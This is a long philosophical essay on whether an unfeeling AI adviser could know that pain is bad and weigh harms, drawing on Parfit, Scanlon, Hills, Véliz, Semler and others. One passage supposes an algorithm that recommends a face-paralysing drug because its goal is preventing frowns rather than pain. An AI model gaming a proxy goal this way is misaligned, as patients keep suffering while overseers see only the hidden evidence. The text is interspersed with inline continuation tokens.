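Imagine a torturer who enjoys his work and is good at it. He remembers his own injuries, and he can tell from a victim's breathing when the pain is about to become unbearable. If he came to believe that the victim felt nothing, he would lose interest. How far real sadists or psychopaths resemble him is a question for psychologists, but he seems possible, and he does not seem ignorant of suffering.

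Hare's principle implies that the torturer must want not to suffer like this if he were in the victim's place. He no doubt does, but he can go on torturing someone else without frustrating that wish. He would have to stop only if he asked what he morally ought to do and looked for an answer he could accept from both his own position and the victim's.

Rabinowicz uses sadism to challenge the principle itself, and suggests that it needs qualifying. I may know that I would want to cause pain if I were sadistic, but this does not make me want to cause pain in that imagined case, because I think the desire is corrupt. One could restrict the principle to desires that are not corrupt, and a desire to escape agony would surely qualify. But then a person has to judge which desires are corrupt before she can use the principle to determine which ones to share, so she needs some evaluative knowledge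 that the principle does not supply.

On Atiq's account, the torturer is not acquainted with his victim's agony. If he were, he would feel the victim's aversion to it, though his delight might be stronger. But the nurse who later treats the victim is not acquainted with the agony either. Atiq also considers whether someone acquainted with everybody's desires would share the torturer's desire to hurt people. He replies that the needs of others would outweigh that desire, and that such desires are likely to depend on ignorance of suffering. But this torturer is ignorant of suffering only in the way the nurse is.

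Marshall's more natural answer is that the torturer's experience of his victim is pleasant and so does not reveal the victim's pain. The torturer is like someone who knows from an instrument that a rose is red but sees it as grey. He lacks something real, but this need not make any of his beliefs false. A torturer who wants to cause as much suffering as he can must be able to tell which of two torments is worse. He and a kind doctor could agree completely on the ranking and use it for opposite purposes. So a person can weigh suffering accurately without caring about the victim. But the example does not show that a being without affect could do the same, since the torturer has felt pain himself and plainly still has feelings.

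### Changing the channel

A man sees a film about a famine, finds it unbearable and changes the channel. Unlike the torturer, he feels distress at other people's suffering, but he relieves only his own distress.

Hare thinks it is irrational to decide what ought to happen to people without considering the facts about them. But the man may not be deciding what ought to happen to anyone, and Hare accepts that it is sometimes rational to deprive oneself of information.

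Atiq criticizes the man for lacking intellectual courage, which Atiq defines as a disposition to hold on to knowledge even when it is uncomfortable, out of a desire to know for its own sake. If the man could feel the famine victims' hunger directly, he could make his experience more bearable either by feeding them or by having a neuroscientist switch off his access to their minds. Only feeding them would leave his ability to know intact. Atiq thinks that changing the channel or taking a pill against empathy is like having the access switched off, and shows the same weakness as believing something because it is comforting.

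People constantly stop attending to things, and clearly they are not all cowards. Atiq agrees that nobody has a duty to count the blades of grass on a lawn. But a person who ignores the lawn just isn't interested in it, while the man with the film turns away because what he sees is hard to bear. Atiq also accepts that people who keep looking usually do so out of concern for the victims. He thinks a desire to know may strengthen that concern, and that wanting to know what someone is going through is often a way of caring about them.

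This is a plausible criticism of the man, but it does not show that courage leads to help. A photographer might love the truth, watch the famine for months in great distress and never give anyone food. Atiq says that helping is the only psychologically viable way for an empathic person to meet the challenge, but the photographer seems to meet it without helping. Conversely, a surgeon may train herself not to feel her patients' distress so that her hands stay steady, and it would be odd to think less of her for giving up that feeling in order to help.

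Marshall can say that the man was never compassionate. In *Empathy vs Compassion*, Bollen and Marshall (2024) distinguish compassion, which directs attention and motivation towards the other creature, from emotional contagion, which does not. The man's attention was on how bad he felt. But Atiq raises a different case, in which someone feels compassion, learns from it what the suffering is like and then walks away. She may remember what she learned, so Marshall has to explain why she should also keep feeling compassion.

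The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sharpens the problem by imagining a drug, the Intention-Stopper, that lets people feel compassion but prevents them from acting on it. Someone who took it would be in touch with the suffering and avoid the burden of helping, so if she ought to refuse the drug, the reason cannot be that she would know less.

### What an indifferent adviser would lack

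Suppose Atiq is right that acquaintance with the woman's suffering would necessarily motivate. Then the adviser lacks this acquaintance, as do the woman's doctors and husband. But Atiq allows that they can still know that her pain is bad. He does not say that a being with no feelings could know this. If it could not, the reason would have to be that it has never felt pain, not that it is indifferent to hers.

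If Marshall is right, the adviser lacks something that a compassionate husband has, which is a way of experiencing his wife that reveals her pain. But Marshall also holds that something is objectively bad if anyone in touch with it *would* feel averse to it. The adviser, like the pharmacologist who has never hallucinated, could learn from other people that the pain meets this condition, without being in touch with the pain itself. It would then have good reason to believe that the pain is bad, provided it can understand what "bad" means.

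Compassion might also be a poor way to compare harms. Bollen and Marshall say that it never includes reflecting on how well one's reaction matches what the other creature feels. Someone choosing between two patients needs that reflection, because one of them may be better at evoking compassion. Marshall thinks people can feel compassion for many individuals at once by making each response proportionally less intense, but he concedes that in complicated cases no human being could be in touch with everyone affected. A hospital that divides its budget among thousands of patients has to rely on records and comparisons, even if its managers are compassionate.

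Even perfect acquaintance with a victim's experience would not reveal some harms. Atiq notes that we can wrong people in ways they cannot feel, for example by lying to them. A doctor who shared every feeling of the contented girl whose parents kept her out of school would find no suffering to be averse to.

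## The case for knowing harms by description

People find out about the harm to the contented girl by comparing her life with one she could have led, which they can do from descriptions. Some philosophers think a judge can know about pain in much the same way. On this view, victims have to feel the pain, but the judge only has to know that they feel it and what follows from it.

### Agony as a reason

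Thomas Scanlon and Derek Parfit, whom Johnston criticises for starting from beliefs about value, are rationalists about reasons. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon takes a reason to be a consideration that counts in favour of something, and he thinks nobody can explain the idea in simpler terms. The fact that an act would cause someone agony counts against doing it. Recognising this means making a judgement that is true whatever the judge feels or wants. Parfit, in *On What Matters* (2011), compares such truths with those of logic and mathematics, which we discover by thinking.

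Rationalists can agree that feeling matters a great deal. Parfit thinks a painful sensation is bad for someone because she dislikes it while having it. Her dislike gives other people a reason to help her, but it doesn't follow that they need feelings of their own to recognise that reason.

Scanlon's account of value also removes a difficulty that Russell's principle created for the adviser. On that principle, the adviser cannot understand "bad" if the word refers to something one can encounter only by feeling it. But Scanlon holds that for something to be bad is for it to have other properties that give people reasons, such as reasons to prevent it. Badness is therefore not a further quality of pain alongside burning and throbbing. To understand "bad", the adviser needs the idea of a reason, which it already uses when it treats a scan as a reason to believe that a bone is broken.

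In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit describes a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way unless they will happen on a Tuesday. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that he will suffer on Tuesday, and when the day comes he will hate it as much as anyone would. He is fully acquainted with pain, but he mistakenly treats the name of the day as a reason to care less about it. A mind that had never felt anything could point out this mistake to him.

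However, such a mind could show that he is arbitrary only because he cares about pain on the other days. Someone indifferent to all his future pain would at least treat the days alike. Parfit thinks this man would also be failing to respond to a reason. But since the man isn't being arbitrary, Parfit has to say that one can simply see that future agony is worth avoiding. Anyone who understands "two", "three" and "five" has what she needs to see that two and three make five. Whether the adviser likewise has what it needs to see that agony is worth avoiding depends on whether it understands "agony".

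### Borrowing a concept from other people

Ball (2009), in *There Are No Phenomenal Concepts*, argues that someone can think about an experience without ever having had it. He starts from Tyler Burge's well-known example of a man with arthritis in his ankles who comes to believe that he also has it in his thigh. This is impossible, because arthritis is a disease of the joints. But the man does seem to have a false belief about arthritis, which he could not have without the concept of arthritis.

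Burge concludes that a person can have a concept of something he understands badly, because he lets other speakers settle what his word applies to. The alternative is that the man has a private concept, "tharthritis", which covers both joints and thighs, and is wrong only about what the word "arthritis" means. If that were so, he ought to protest that his doctor was quibbling about words when she corrected him, but he would accept that he had been wrong about his thigh. He and the doctor also agree that he has arthritis in his ankles, which would be hard to explain if they were thinking of different diseases.

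Many philosophers think that concepts of experience are an exception, and that nobody normally acquires them without having the experience. Ball replies that people get these concepts wrong too and accept correction. For example, surprisingly many people believe that nausea is a kind of pain. He also considers what Jackson's Mary might say after leaving her room: "I used to wonder what it's like to see red, but now I know." This could be true only if she could already think about seeing red before her release. And if her concept were new, she would have to learn trivial things with it, such as that what it is like to see red is not a number.

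Ball also imagines a Mary who has never felt pain. The philosopher Ned Block introduces the letter Q for the property of feeling like the pain he is having at that moment. This Mary could come to believe that Q is painful and defer to Block about what else is true of Q. Ball thinks this is enough for her to have the concept. She might not even need Block, since a scientist working alone could stipulate that a word refers to whatever it is like to be in a certain brain state she has never been in. Michael Tye, whom Ball quotes as a defender of concepts that require experience, changed his mind and rejected them in a 2009 book.

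If they are right, the adviser can believe that the woman will be in agony and mean the same thing by it as her doctor does. David Chalmers suggested to Ball that Mary might have only a partial grasp of her borrowed concept, so that she could not use it to gain the knowledge that other people have. Ball answers that a partial grasp does not stop the man with arthritis from learning from his doctor that only joints can have it. Chalmers could also reply that the adviser has the concept that the public word expresses but lacks another that people form by attending to their pain, since in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Knowledge Argument* he distinguishes several concepts of the same quality of experience. Ball objects that we are not aware of having two sets of thoughts about our experiences. This objection is not decisive, because two concepts that always go together might be hard to tell apart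 by introspection.

The arthritis case raises another problem for the rationalist. The man has the concept, but he could have reflected on arthritis for years without discovering that it cannot occur in the thigh, so someone had to tell him. A borrowed concept is therefore enough for learning from other people, but it may be a poor basis for seeing what is true by thinking alone. Parfit needs the adviser to see by thinking alone that agony is worth avoiding.

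The rationalist can say that a better description will fill this gap. Agony is a state that the person in it intensely dislikes because of how it feels. Suppose we discover that a certain high-pitched hum is unbearable to bats. We have no idea what hearing it is like for them, but we can see a reason to switch it off. This seems right, and it suggests that we can know an experience is bad without knowing what it is like. But we know from our own lives what it is to find something unbearable, and the adviser has borrowed that concept too. Some philosophers would not be troubled by this. Jen Semler, for instance, defends the possibility of moral agents that are not conscious.

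### Reconstructing which pains are worse

Even if the adviser can know that pain is bad, the hospital also wants to know how bad different pains are. Nora, an imaginary health economist who has never felt pain, wants to find out which pains are worse than others. She starts by asking people who have had two different pains which was worse. Nearly everyone who has had kidney stones and migraines says the kidney stones were worse, and nearly everyone who has had migraines and sprained ankles says the migraines were. She predicts that people who have had both a kidney stone and a sprained ankle will say the kidney stone was worse, and they do.

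A ranking does not show how much worse one pain is than another, so Nora asks people what trades they would accept. Suppose that, on average, they are indifferent between one hour of kidney stone and four hours of migraine, and between one hour of migraine and six hours of sprained ankle. If the badness of a pain is proportional to how long it lasts, an hour of kidney stone should be as bad as 4 × 6 = 24 hours of sprained ankle. Nora then asks people directly how many hours of sprained ankle would be as bad as an hour of kidney stone. If they say about 24, her scale is consistent. If they say 60, the assumption about time was wrong, perhaps because people get used to a mild pain and stop noticing it.

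To compare pain with the loss of a hand, Nora needs something that people would give up to avoid either, and she chooses years of life. Suppose people with pain like the woman's would accept six years without it in place of ten years with it. Each year of pain is then equivalent to losing 0.4 of a year of life. Suppose people who have lost a hand would accept nine and a half years with both hands in place of ten with one. Each year without the hand is then equivalent to losing 0.05 of a year. If the man has thirty years to live, his loss is 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 years, compared with 0.4 for the woman's single year of pain, so Nora tells the hospital to save the hand. If he had less than eight years to live, she would give the opposite advice, because his loss would be less than 8 × 0.05 = 0.4.

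These figures are invented, and real patients disagree with one another far more than Nora's do. But her method gives an answer she can explain, and she can apply the method to a patient whose case nobody has described before.

She still does not know what any of these pains is like. Her figures would fit any other states that people avoided to the same degree. She can add that a migraine throbs, that light makes it worse and that it keeps people from thinking, but these facts only relate the migraine to more things. Similarly, Jackson concedes that Mary could learn in her room how colours compare, but she could know how red compares with orange without knowing what red is like.

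Nora has measured how strongly people avoid things, and she has to assume that they avoid pains roughly in proportion to how bad the pains are. But people also avoid some harmless things very strongly. A hotel guest might pay a lot not to sleep on the thirteenth floor. Nora can tell superstition from pain to some extent, because the guest may stop paying on reflection, while better information does not make a kidney stone tolerable. Still, someone who has had a kidney stone seems to know directly that it is worth avoiding, whereas Nora has to learn this from other people or from the kind of judgement Parfit describes.

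Other gaps in her knowledge have nothing to do with her never having felt pain. If one patient would give up four years of life to be free of pain and another would give up only one, Nora cannot be sure whether the first is in more pain or simply cares less about living long. An economist who had suffered from migraines would have the same difficulty, because she would have felt only her own pain. A newborn baby cannot make such a trade or describe its pain, so both economists would have to rely on its behaviour and physiology. The one with migraines could also try to imagine what the baby feels, but she could not check whether she was right.

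### What blind people know about colour

People blind from birth are in something like Nora's position with colour. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* cites Locke's blind man, who said that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. Modern studies suggest that blind people know much more about colour than this. According to *Consensus Paper*, a survey of research on abstract concepts, they know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people who lost their sight early in life share the odd intuition that red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

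In their 2019 paper *Knowledge of Animal Appearance Among Sighted and Blind Adults*, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny compared 20 adults who had been blind from birth with two groups of sighted adults, one of 20 and one of 35. The participants ordered animals by size and height, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted participants agreed substantially about everything except colour. Even where they agreed, the blind participants' knowledge was sometimes coarser. For example, according to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, both blind and sighted participants judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows.

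The result for colour is surprising. Sighted people found colour easiest to put into words, so blind people should have done best on it if they learned about animals mainly by remembering descriptions. Kim and her colleagues concluded that they mostly infer what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. An adviser that worked this way would judge an unfamiliar injury by its kind, and would go wrong when the injury was an exception. But the blind participants had not read everything written about animals. The study shows what blind people have picked up from others, which may be much less than descriptions could teach them.

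A second study, *Shared Understanding of Color Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (Kim and other colleagues, 2021), is more encouraging for Nora. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to match in colour more often than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. They also made similar inferences about objects invented by the researchers. So the blind participants had learned from language why things have the colours they do better than they had learned which colours those are. The imaginary philosopher who filled in the table of achievements expected the opposite about harms, since she thought that testimony was enough to know that a harm matters but not to know why.

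She could fairly reply that the participants were explaining why bananas are yellow, not why yellow looks the way it does. Knowing why bananas are yellow is like knowing why a crushed nerve causes pain. A blind person's explanation of the color of bananas gives us no evidence about whether Nora could understand why pain is bad.

Two other findings suggest how a knower like Nora might go wrong. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports a study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately but did not use colour when sorting them into groups. An adviser might similarly know that chronic pain is exhausting but not take this into account unless someone asked. In *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, blind people judged the similarity of birds such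 as a crow and a dove differently from sighted people, and tended to rate them as more alike. An adviser might likewise treat two harms as nearly equal when people who have suffered them find them very different. It is not obvious that the sighted are right about birds, though, since people who live close to nature rely less on how animals look and more on how they behave.

Brain imaging provides some evidence that blind people don't understand colours by likening them to sounds or textures, as Locke's man did. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* reports that when sighted people compared colour words, activity in a visual area reflected how similar the colours were. In blind people, activity in regions associated with language reflected this similarity. Still, everyone in these studies had other senses and knew from them what it is for two qualities to resemble each other.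 They had also felt pain and pleasure, which is presumably how they knew what it is to find anything unpleasant. Language models, some of which reproduce human judgements of colour from text alone, are closer to the adviser in this respect.

### Firth's ideal observer

Roderick Firth's 1952 paper *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* describes a judge who knows every non-ethical fact and is consistent, disinterested and dispassionate. These traits seem to suit the rationalist, but Firth also makes the judge "omnipercipient", meaning he can imagine anything, including any experience, as vividly as if it were happening to him. Firth includes this trait because people sometimes think themselves unfit to judge a question when they cannot properly imagine the relevant facts.

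This looks like a concession to those who think feeling is necessary. The observer already knows every fact about the woman's pain, so if descriptions could convey everything relevant, imagining her pain would add nothing. It is also hard to see how he could imagine agony as vividly as if he were in it without finding it unpleasant. Firth can accept this, because by "dispassionate" he mainly means free of emotions directed at particular people as such, like jealousy or personal hatred. Firth says the observer is otherwise a normal human being, which makes him much less like the hospital's adviser than the word "dispassionate" suggests.

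But the observer may not need his imagination to know anything. Kawall explains that, in theories of this kind, an act is right because an ideal observer would have a favourable attitude to it, not because he is an expert who detects that it is right. The observer might have to imagine the pain vividly because human beings do not react fully to what they cannot picture. In that case, other people could know what is right even if they could not imagine as he does, as long as they knew how he would react. Nora could try to work this out by studying the reactions of calm, impartial people who had suffered both kinds of harm.

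Rankin (2010) argues in *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory* that the ideal judge should be passionate, because passion motivates action and a passionate judge brings ethical decisions within human reach. Neither is a reason to think that a dispassionate judge would be less accurate.

### A God who cannot suffer

Many theists have believed in a judge who is less like a human being than Firth's observer is. Their God knows everything, including how badly people suffer, but cannot suffer. If such a God is possible, a being can know all about harms without ever having been harmed.

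David Blumenfeld argued in 1978 that an omniscient and omnipotent God is impossible. Nagasawa (2003), in *Divine Omniscience and Experience*, sets out the argument as follows. Nobody can fully comprehend fear, frustration and despair without having experienced them. An omniscient God would have to comprehend them fully. But an omnipotent God could not experience them, because they imply a weakness he could not have. So no God is both omniscient and necessarily omnipotent. The first premise has to hold in every possible situation, since otherwise an omnipotent God could make it false.

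Torin Alter suggests three ways in which God might comprehend fear without having been afraid:

- He might directly perceive the fear in a human mind.
- He might be acquainted with the components of fear and work out what it would be like to combine them.
- He might give himself the memory that someone who had been afraid would have.

Nagasawa objects that each of Alter's suggestions conflicts with traditional doctrine. On that doctrine, God does not depend on his creatures for knowledge, does not reason from one thing to another, and has neither a body to store memories in nor any false beliefs about his past. These objections would not apply to the hospital's adviser, which may depend on people, reason and have hardware. But Alter's suggestions would not show that the adviser can know pain from descriptions, because in each of them the knower has something very close to the experience itself.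 The second suggestion comes nearest to description. It might help Nora if she had been frightened and seasick, because she could try to build an idea of pain from those experiences, but the adviser has no such experiences to start from.

Zagzebski, in *Omnisubjectivity*, agrees with Blumenfeld that a knower needs more than true descriptions, but draws the opposite conclusion about God. She holds that no one can know what a conscious state is like without adopting it, at least in imagination, so an omniscient God must adopt every conscious state of every creature. She models this on empathy. When a woman empathises with a friend whose mother has died, she takes on the friend's grief from the friend's point of view, while remaining aware that her own grief is a copy. God's copies would be perfect in quality and strength.

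Zagzebski adds that a copy of a judgement is not a judgement, so God can empathise with a person's mistaken belief without sharing it. But she thinks that anyone who copies an emotion has that emotion, and that copying a sensation produces another sensation or something close to one. It seems to follow that her God feels something very like every pain. In a later article on the Trinity, Zagzebski writes that the Father grasps the Son's suffering as if from the Son's point of view, while knowing that he himself is the Father. Mullins argues that such a God is incompatible with classical theism.

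So Blumenfeld's argument and Zagzebski's theory both count against the possibility of a being who grasps suffering completely without feeling anything like it. The traditional idea of God also gives little support to the case of Nora. Thomas Aquinas held that God sees all things at once in himself and does not reason his way to them, whereas Nora works through patients' reports.

Blumenfeld's and Zagzebski's arguments both leave room for knowing harms by description. Blumenfeld's premise is about fully comprehending despair, and a God who fell short of that might still know that despair is bad and that one person's despair is worse than another's. Ball would reject the premise if fully comprehending despair meant only having the concept. Zagzebski does not claim that Mary learns a new fact when she sees red, and she says that the deeper grasp she describes may be understanding rather than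 knowledge. She says that a being with total empathy would have a much deeper grasp of what is good for someone, but she does not argue that it would rank harms differently from a being who knew every true proposition but lacked that empathy.

Zagzebski also thinks that there is nothing it is like to be a person who will never exist. In *Omnisubjectivity, counteractuals, and relating perfectly to subjectivity*, Green (2026) uses God's relation to such people to show a tension between standards for relating perfectly to someone's subjectivity. A similar problem arises for prevented harms. The hospital will prevent either the woman's pain or the loss of the man's hand, so one of these harms will never happen. If there is nothing it is like to have an experience that nobody ever has, then even a perfectly empathetic God could not compare the two harms by empathy alone. He would have to infer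 what the prevented harm would have been like from what he knew about the patient and about people who had suffered something similar.

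## Moral understanding learned from testimony

Nora, the health economist who has never felt pain, could rank pains because patients had told her what they would give up to avoid each one. Most people readily rely on others for facts about medicine but are more uneasy about relying on them for moral judgements.

Suppose a surgeon invites a medical student to practise an internal examination on an anaesthetised woman who has not consented. The student sees no problem, since the woman will feel nothing and never find out. A friend tells the student it would be wrong. She believes him and refuses, but she has no idea why it would be wrong. Her belief is true and she has good reason to trust him, yet something seems to be missing. Nobody would mind if she took his word for the correct dose of an anaesthetic.

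The contrast is puzzling if there are moral facts. Some of them are presumably hard to discover, and some people are presumably better than others at discovering them, so consulting those people ought to be as sensible as consulting a geographer. Some philosophers conclude that moral judgements do not state facts. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, discusses several other explanations. Perhaps there is no moral knowledge, or people cannot pass it on by telling. Or perhaps they can, but a person who trusts moral testimony gives up a chance to understand, or damages her own character.

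The child whose parent told her that teasing a stammerer is bad seems to know that it is. If there were no moral knowledge, or no way of passing it on, she could not have learned this from her parent, and the hospital's adviser could not learn from patients even that causing pain is wrong. On the more plausible explanations, the medical student knows the examination would be wrong but lacks something else.

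### What the student lacks

Hills (2009), in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, thinks it is moral understanding, a grasp of why something is right or wrong. She connects this with six abilities, which Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, later uses in an argument about machines. Let p be a moral claim and q the reason why it is true. For the student, p is that the examination would be wrong, and q is that the woman has not agreed to it. To understand why p, the student must be able to:

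1. follow someone else's explanation of why p;
2. explain why p in her own words;
3. conclude from q that p is true, or probably true;
4. draw a similar conclusion, p′, from a similar reason, q′;
5. give q as the explanation when she learns that p;
6. give q′ as the explanation when she learns that p′.

The friend could tell the student q as well as p, and the student could then repeat the explanation. But if she saw no objection to filming the woman's operation for a lecture without asking her, she would lack the fourth ability. Nobody can give another person an ability just by stating a fact. Still, people acquire abilities like these largely by listening. Children hear adults explain why things are wrong, try out their own explanations and get corrected. So it is plausible that taking someone's word on a single occasion gives knowledge without understanding, but this leaves open whether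 a learner who had studied thousands of explanations could acquire all six abilities.

According to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Hills and Sarah McGrath both argue that moral deference is incompatible with morally worthy action. The student leaves the woman alone because her friend said so, when the fact that the woman hadn't agreed should have been reason enough. In *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*, Altepeter quotes Hills's description of a virtuous person as "her own moral compass", in contrast to someone who merely has access to one.

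The blog post *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) accepts that understanding is valuable in ways that mere knowledge is not, but denies that this is a reason to disregard reliable testimony. Relying on testimony may be less than ideal without being bad. If the student ignored her friend, she would not understand the matter any better and would probably go ahead with the examination.

Guy Fletcher (2016), in *Moral Testimony: Once More with Feeling*, attributes the oddity of the student's position to her lack of moral sentiment. We expect someone who thinks an act wrong to have some feeling against it, such as guilt or indignation, and it is hard to acquire such a feeling just by being told that the act is wrong. She is a little like someone who calls a film moving because a critic did.

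We can separate the two explanations by changing the story. Suppose the student works out for herself that patients should decide who touches them, and concludes that the examination would be wrong, but feels nothing about it. She may seem cold, but she can judge the case of the film. Suppose instead that she is horrified because her friend is, but still cannot say why the examination would be wrong. She has the sentiment, but she may be no better prepared for the next case. Hills seems to explain better what the original student lacks as a judge, and Fletcher seems to explain better why we find her a bit strange. The adviser would certainly lack the sentiment, but it is less obvious whether it would lack the understanding.

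In *A Defense of Moral Deference*, David Enoch (2014) argues that people in the student's position should often defer. His example is a friend who opposes their country's wars from the start, while Enoch tends to support them and later comes to agree with the friend. If the friend's judgment is more reliable, Enoch increases the risk of doing wrong when he relies on his own. Other people would bear much of that risk, and it would be self-indulgent to impose it on them for the sake of his own moral achievement. He can accept everything Hills says about the value of understanding and still think that avoiding wronging people matters more.

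A hospital that consults the adviser is itself asking for moral testimony. If the adviser is more reliable than the managers, Enoch's argument supports following its advice, whatever it lacks. But the managers would need evidence that it is more reliable, and they can't just count how often it agrees with them, because by that measure it could never be more reliable than they are.

### Where a chain of testimony begins

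Patients' testimony usually passes through several people before it reaches someone like the adviser. The woman describes her pain to a nurse, who writes "severe" in the notes. A researcher counts the notes, and a textbook reports the result.

A chain of testimony need not begin with the victim. A vet can see that a fox in a trap is in pain, and a toxicologist can predict that a new gas would burn people's lungs before anyone has breathed it. It is harder to imagine such a chain in a world where nobody had ever felt anything bad. The vet recognises the fox's pain partly because she knows how people and animals behave when they are hurt, and the toxicologist knows what burns do to people. So it seems that someone must have suffered, though perhaps not from the harm in question, and they need not have told anyone.

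It does not follow that everyone further along the chain must have suffered too. In *Learning from Words*, Jennifer Lackey (2008) describes a schoolteacher who believes in creation but teaches evolution accurately because she thinks it is her duty. Her pupils can learn from her that humans evolved, although she doesn't believe it and so doesn't know it. If people can pass on knowledge they don't have, a nurse can surely pass on what a patient knows about a pain the nurse has never felt.

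Unlike a speaker who merely passes the message on, the last hearer has to understand it. If the adviser can borrow the concept of pain from other people, as Ball argues, it can understand the message without having felt pain. But people often describe one pain by comparing it to another. A patient who says she has "a toothache in my hip" conveys a good deal to someone who has had toothache. The adviser would have to rely on what other people have said about toothache, and many of them will have compared it to something else. It would therefore need more testimony than a human listener to learn the same amount.

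Testimony also loses detail. The nurse's word "severe" covers pains that the woman herself would never confuse. A reader who has been in severe pain may supply the missing detail from memory, but she may be remembering a different kind of pain from the woman's. The adviser cannot make that mistake, but it can draw only on other reports.

### Reasons, instructions and proxies

Véliz thinks that no amount of testimony would be enough for moral understanding. She imagines moral zombies, creatures who behave just as people do in moral matters but feel nothing. They give to charity and protect the vulnerable, but also insult and betray. She thinks algorithms already resemble them in a few tasks. A moral zombie might move if you asked it to stop stepping on your foot because it hurts, but Véliz doubts that it would be responding to your reason if it had never felt pain. Similarly, she thinks a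 robot that offers to carry a woman's shopping is following an instruction. The woman's aching arms are not a reason for the robot, because it has no desires and no idea what aching arms feel like.

The claim that the robot has no idea how aching arms feel is about knowledge, while the claim that it has no desires is about motivation. The torturer knows exactly what hurts but has no desire to prevent it, so knowledge of pain doesn't guarantee that motivation. Only the first claim bears on whether the adviser can know that the woman's pain is bad.

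Véliz also argues that a system without feeling can at best follow proxies for moral reasons. A programmer who wants an algorithm not to make people suffer might instruct it not to make them frown or cry. But doctors rightly vaccinate children even when it makes them cry. The programmer can add an exception for vaccinations, but she will not foresee every case, and the algorithm will keep following its rule in those she missed. Véliz takes this to support the view that morality is not codifiable, meaning that nobody could write moral rules that even a morally incompetent person could apply well.

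This argument matters for the hospital because it predicts that the adviser will make mistakes. Vaccination is not the best example, because the needle really does hurt. An algorithm that aimed directly at preventing pain would also reject vaccination unless it took the disease into account, so the mistake there is that the programmer forgot the benefit. A better example would be a drug that paralyses the facial muscles. A woman in severe pain who was given it would stop frowning but go on suffering. An algorithm whose goal was to prevent frowns would recommend the drug, but a person who uses frowns as evidence of pain would realise that it had only removed the evidence.

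A system without feeling could perhaps use frowns as evidence too. It would have to treat pain as what matters, and frowns, a racing pulse and the patient's own words as signs of pain, any of which can mislead. One could test this by describing the drug to it. Disapproval would show that it was not just trying to prevent frowns, though not that it knew what pain was, since it might have read about similar drugs. Semler adds that if moral judgement cannot be reduced to rules, this is a problem with how people program machines, and a machine need not follow a rulebook. The image of a programmer adding exceptions one by one is less accurate for a system that learns from examples, though how reliably such systems judge has to be measured.

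Some of Véliz's other arguments concern only responsibility. Locking a robot in a cell would not punish it, because it does not value freedom. If people blamed algorithms for the harm they cause, the people who designed and commissioned them would escape blame and have less reason to be careful. Himma, in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, likewise holds that it makes sense to praise or censure only beings that can have conscious states such as pride and shame. But a medical textbook can correctly state which drug to prescribe, even though nobody can punish it either.

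### Semler's robot

Semler argues that engineers could build an agent that had all the abilities moral agency requires without being conscious.

To help someone because it is right, a robot would need beliefs and desires, but Semler thinks that these often have no feeling attached. Someone who believes that Switzerland is a country packs her passport when she goes to Zurich, but having that belief doesn't feel like anything. A teacher can want a marker to write on the whiteboard without feeling any desire for it. A robot could similarly believe that it is right to help a stranger, want to do what is right, and help for that reason. Véliz would say that her shopping robot has no desires because it feels nothing. So they disagree partly about what a desire is, and many philosophers define desires by what they lead people to do.

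It would also need moral concepts. Semler distinguishes a first-personal concept of pain, which includes what pain feels like, from a third-personal one, which people use to think about someone else's pain. A robot with only the second would know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. Semler thinks this is enough for it to know its obligations and how to meet them. That is plausible for an obligation not to step on people's feet, which a robot can meet without knowing how much a crushed toe hurts. But the hospital has to know how much the pain matters compared with the hand, and knowing only that pain is bad does not settle this.

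According to Semler, to respond to moral reasons a robot must notice what is morally relevant, treat it as counting for or against an action, and change its decision when the relevant facts change. Someone can have one of these abilities and lack another. For example, a man may know that pain is a reason not to do something and still hurt people because he cannot read their faces. Véliz says that an agent must be able to feel the pull of a reason in order to change course because of it. Semler replies that people sometimes follow their reasoning when they feel no pull, or when they feel pulled the other way. If we learned that someone had made a series of sensible moral decisions without being influenced by feelings, we would not conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons.

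Finally, Semler argues that none of Hills's six abilities requires consciousness, since all of them are abilities to reason and to apply concepts to new cases. This seems right for the medical student's case, where the reason is that the woman has not agreed. It is less clear when the reason is itself a feeling. Suppose a patient on a new painkiller says that her pain is as strong as ever but "further away". The fourth ability would include telling from this whether the drug has helped her. A person who once had morphine might see at once what she means. The adviser could ask whether she sleeps better and would take the drug again, and might well reach the same conclusion. Hills's list does not rule out an agent without feelings, but such an agent might not be able to use these abilities on everything patients say.

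Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, objects that Hills's account is too narrow. She takes moral understanding to be the ability to know right from wrong, and thinks Hills cannot explain why first-hand experience matters so much for acquiring it. Someone may recognise a remark as cruel because similar remarks once hurt her, even if she cannot put the reason into words. But Semler points out that, for Sliwa, feeling is only one of several ways to gain moral understanding. Semler infers that a machine could use the others, though she concedes that its grasp of what makes acts wrong might be less rich.

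### The blind user of a colour detector

Raffaele Rodogno (2016) raises a harder problem about concepts, which Semler discusses. He thinks we can use the concept "morally wrong" correctly only if we have mastered when certain emotions are appropriate. He compares this with the case of a blind woman who has a device that identifies the frequency of the light from everything she touches. She can make most of the inferences about colours that sighted people make, but she cannot grasp how colours connect with states such as calmness, tiredness or happiness, because these connections depend on how the colours look. Rodogno thinks a being without moral emotions would miss something similar about wrongness.

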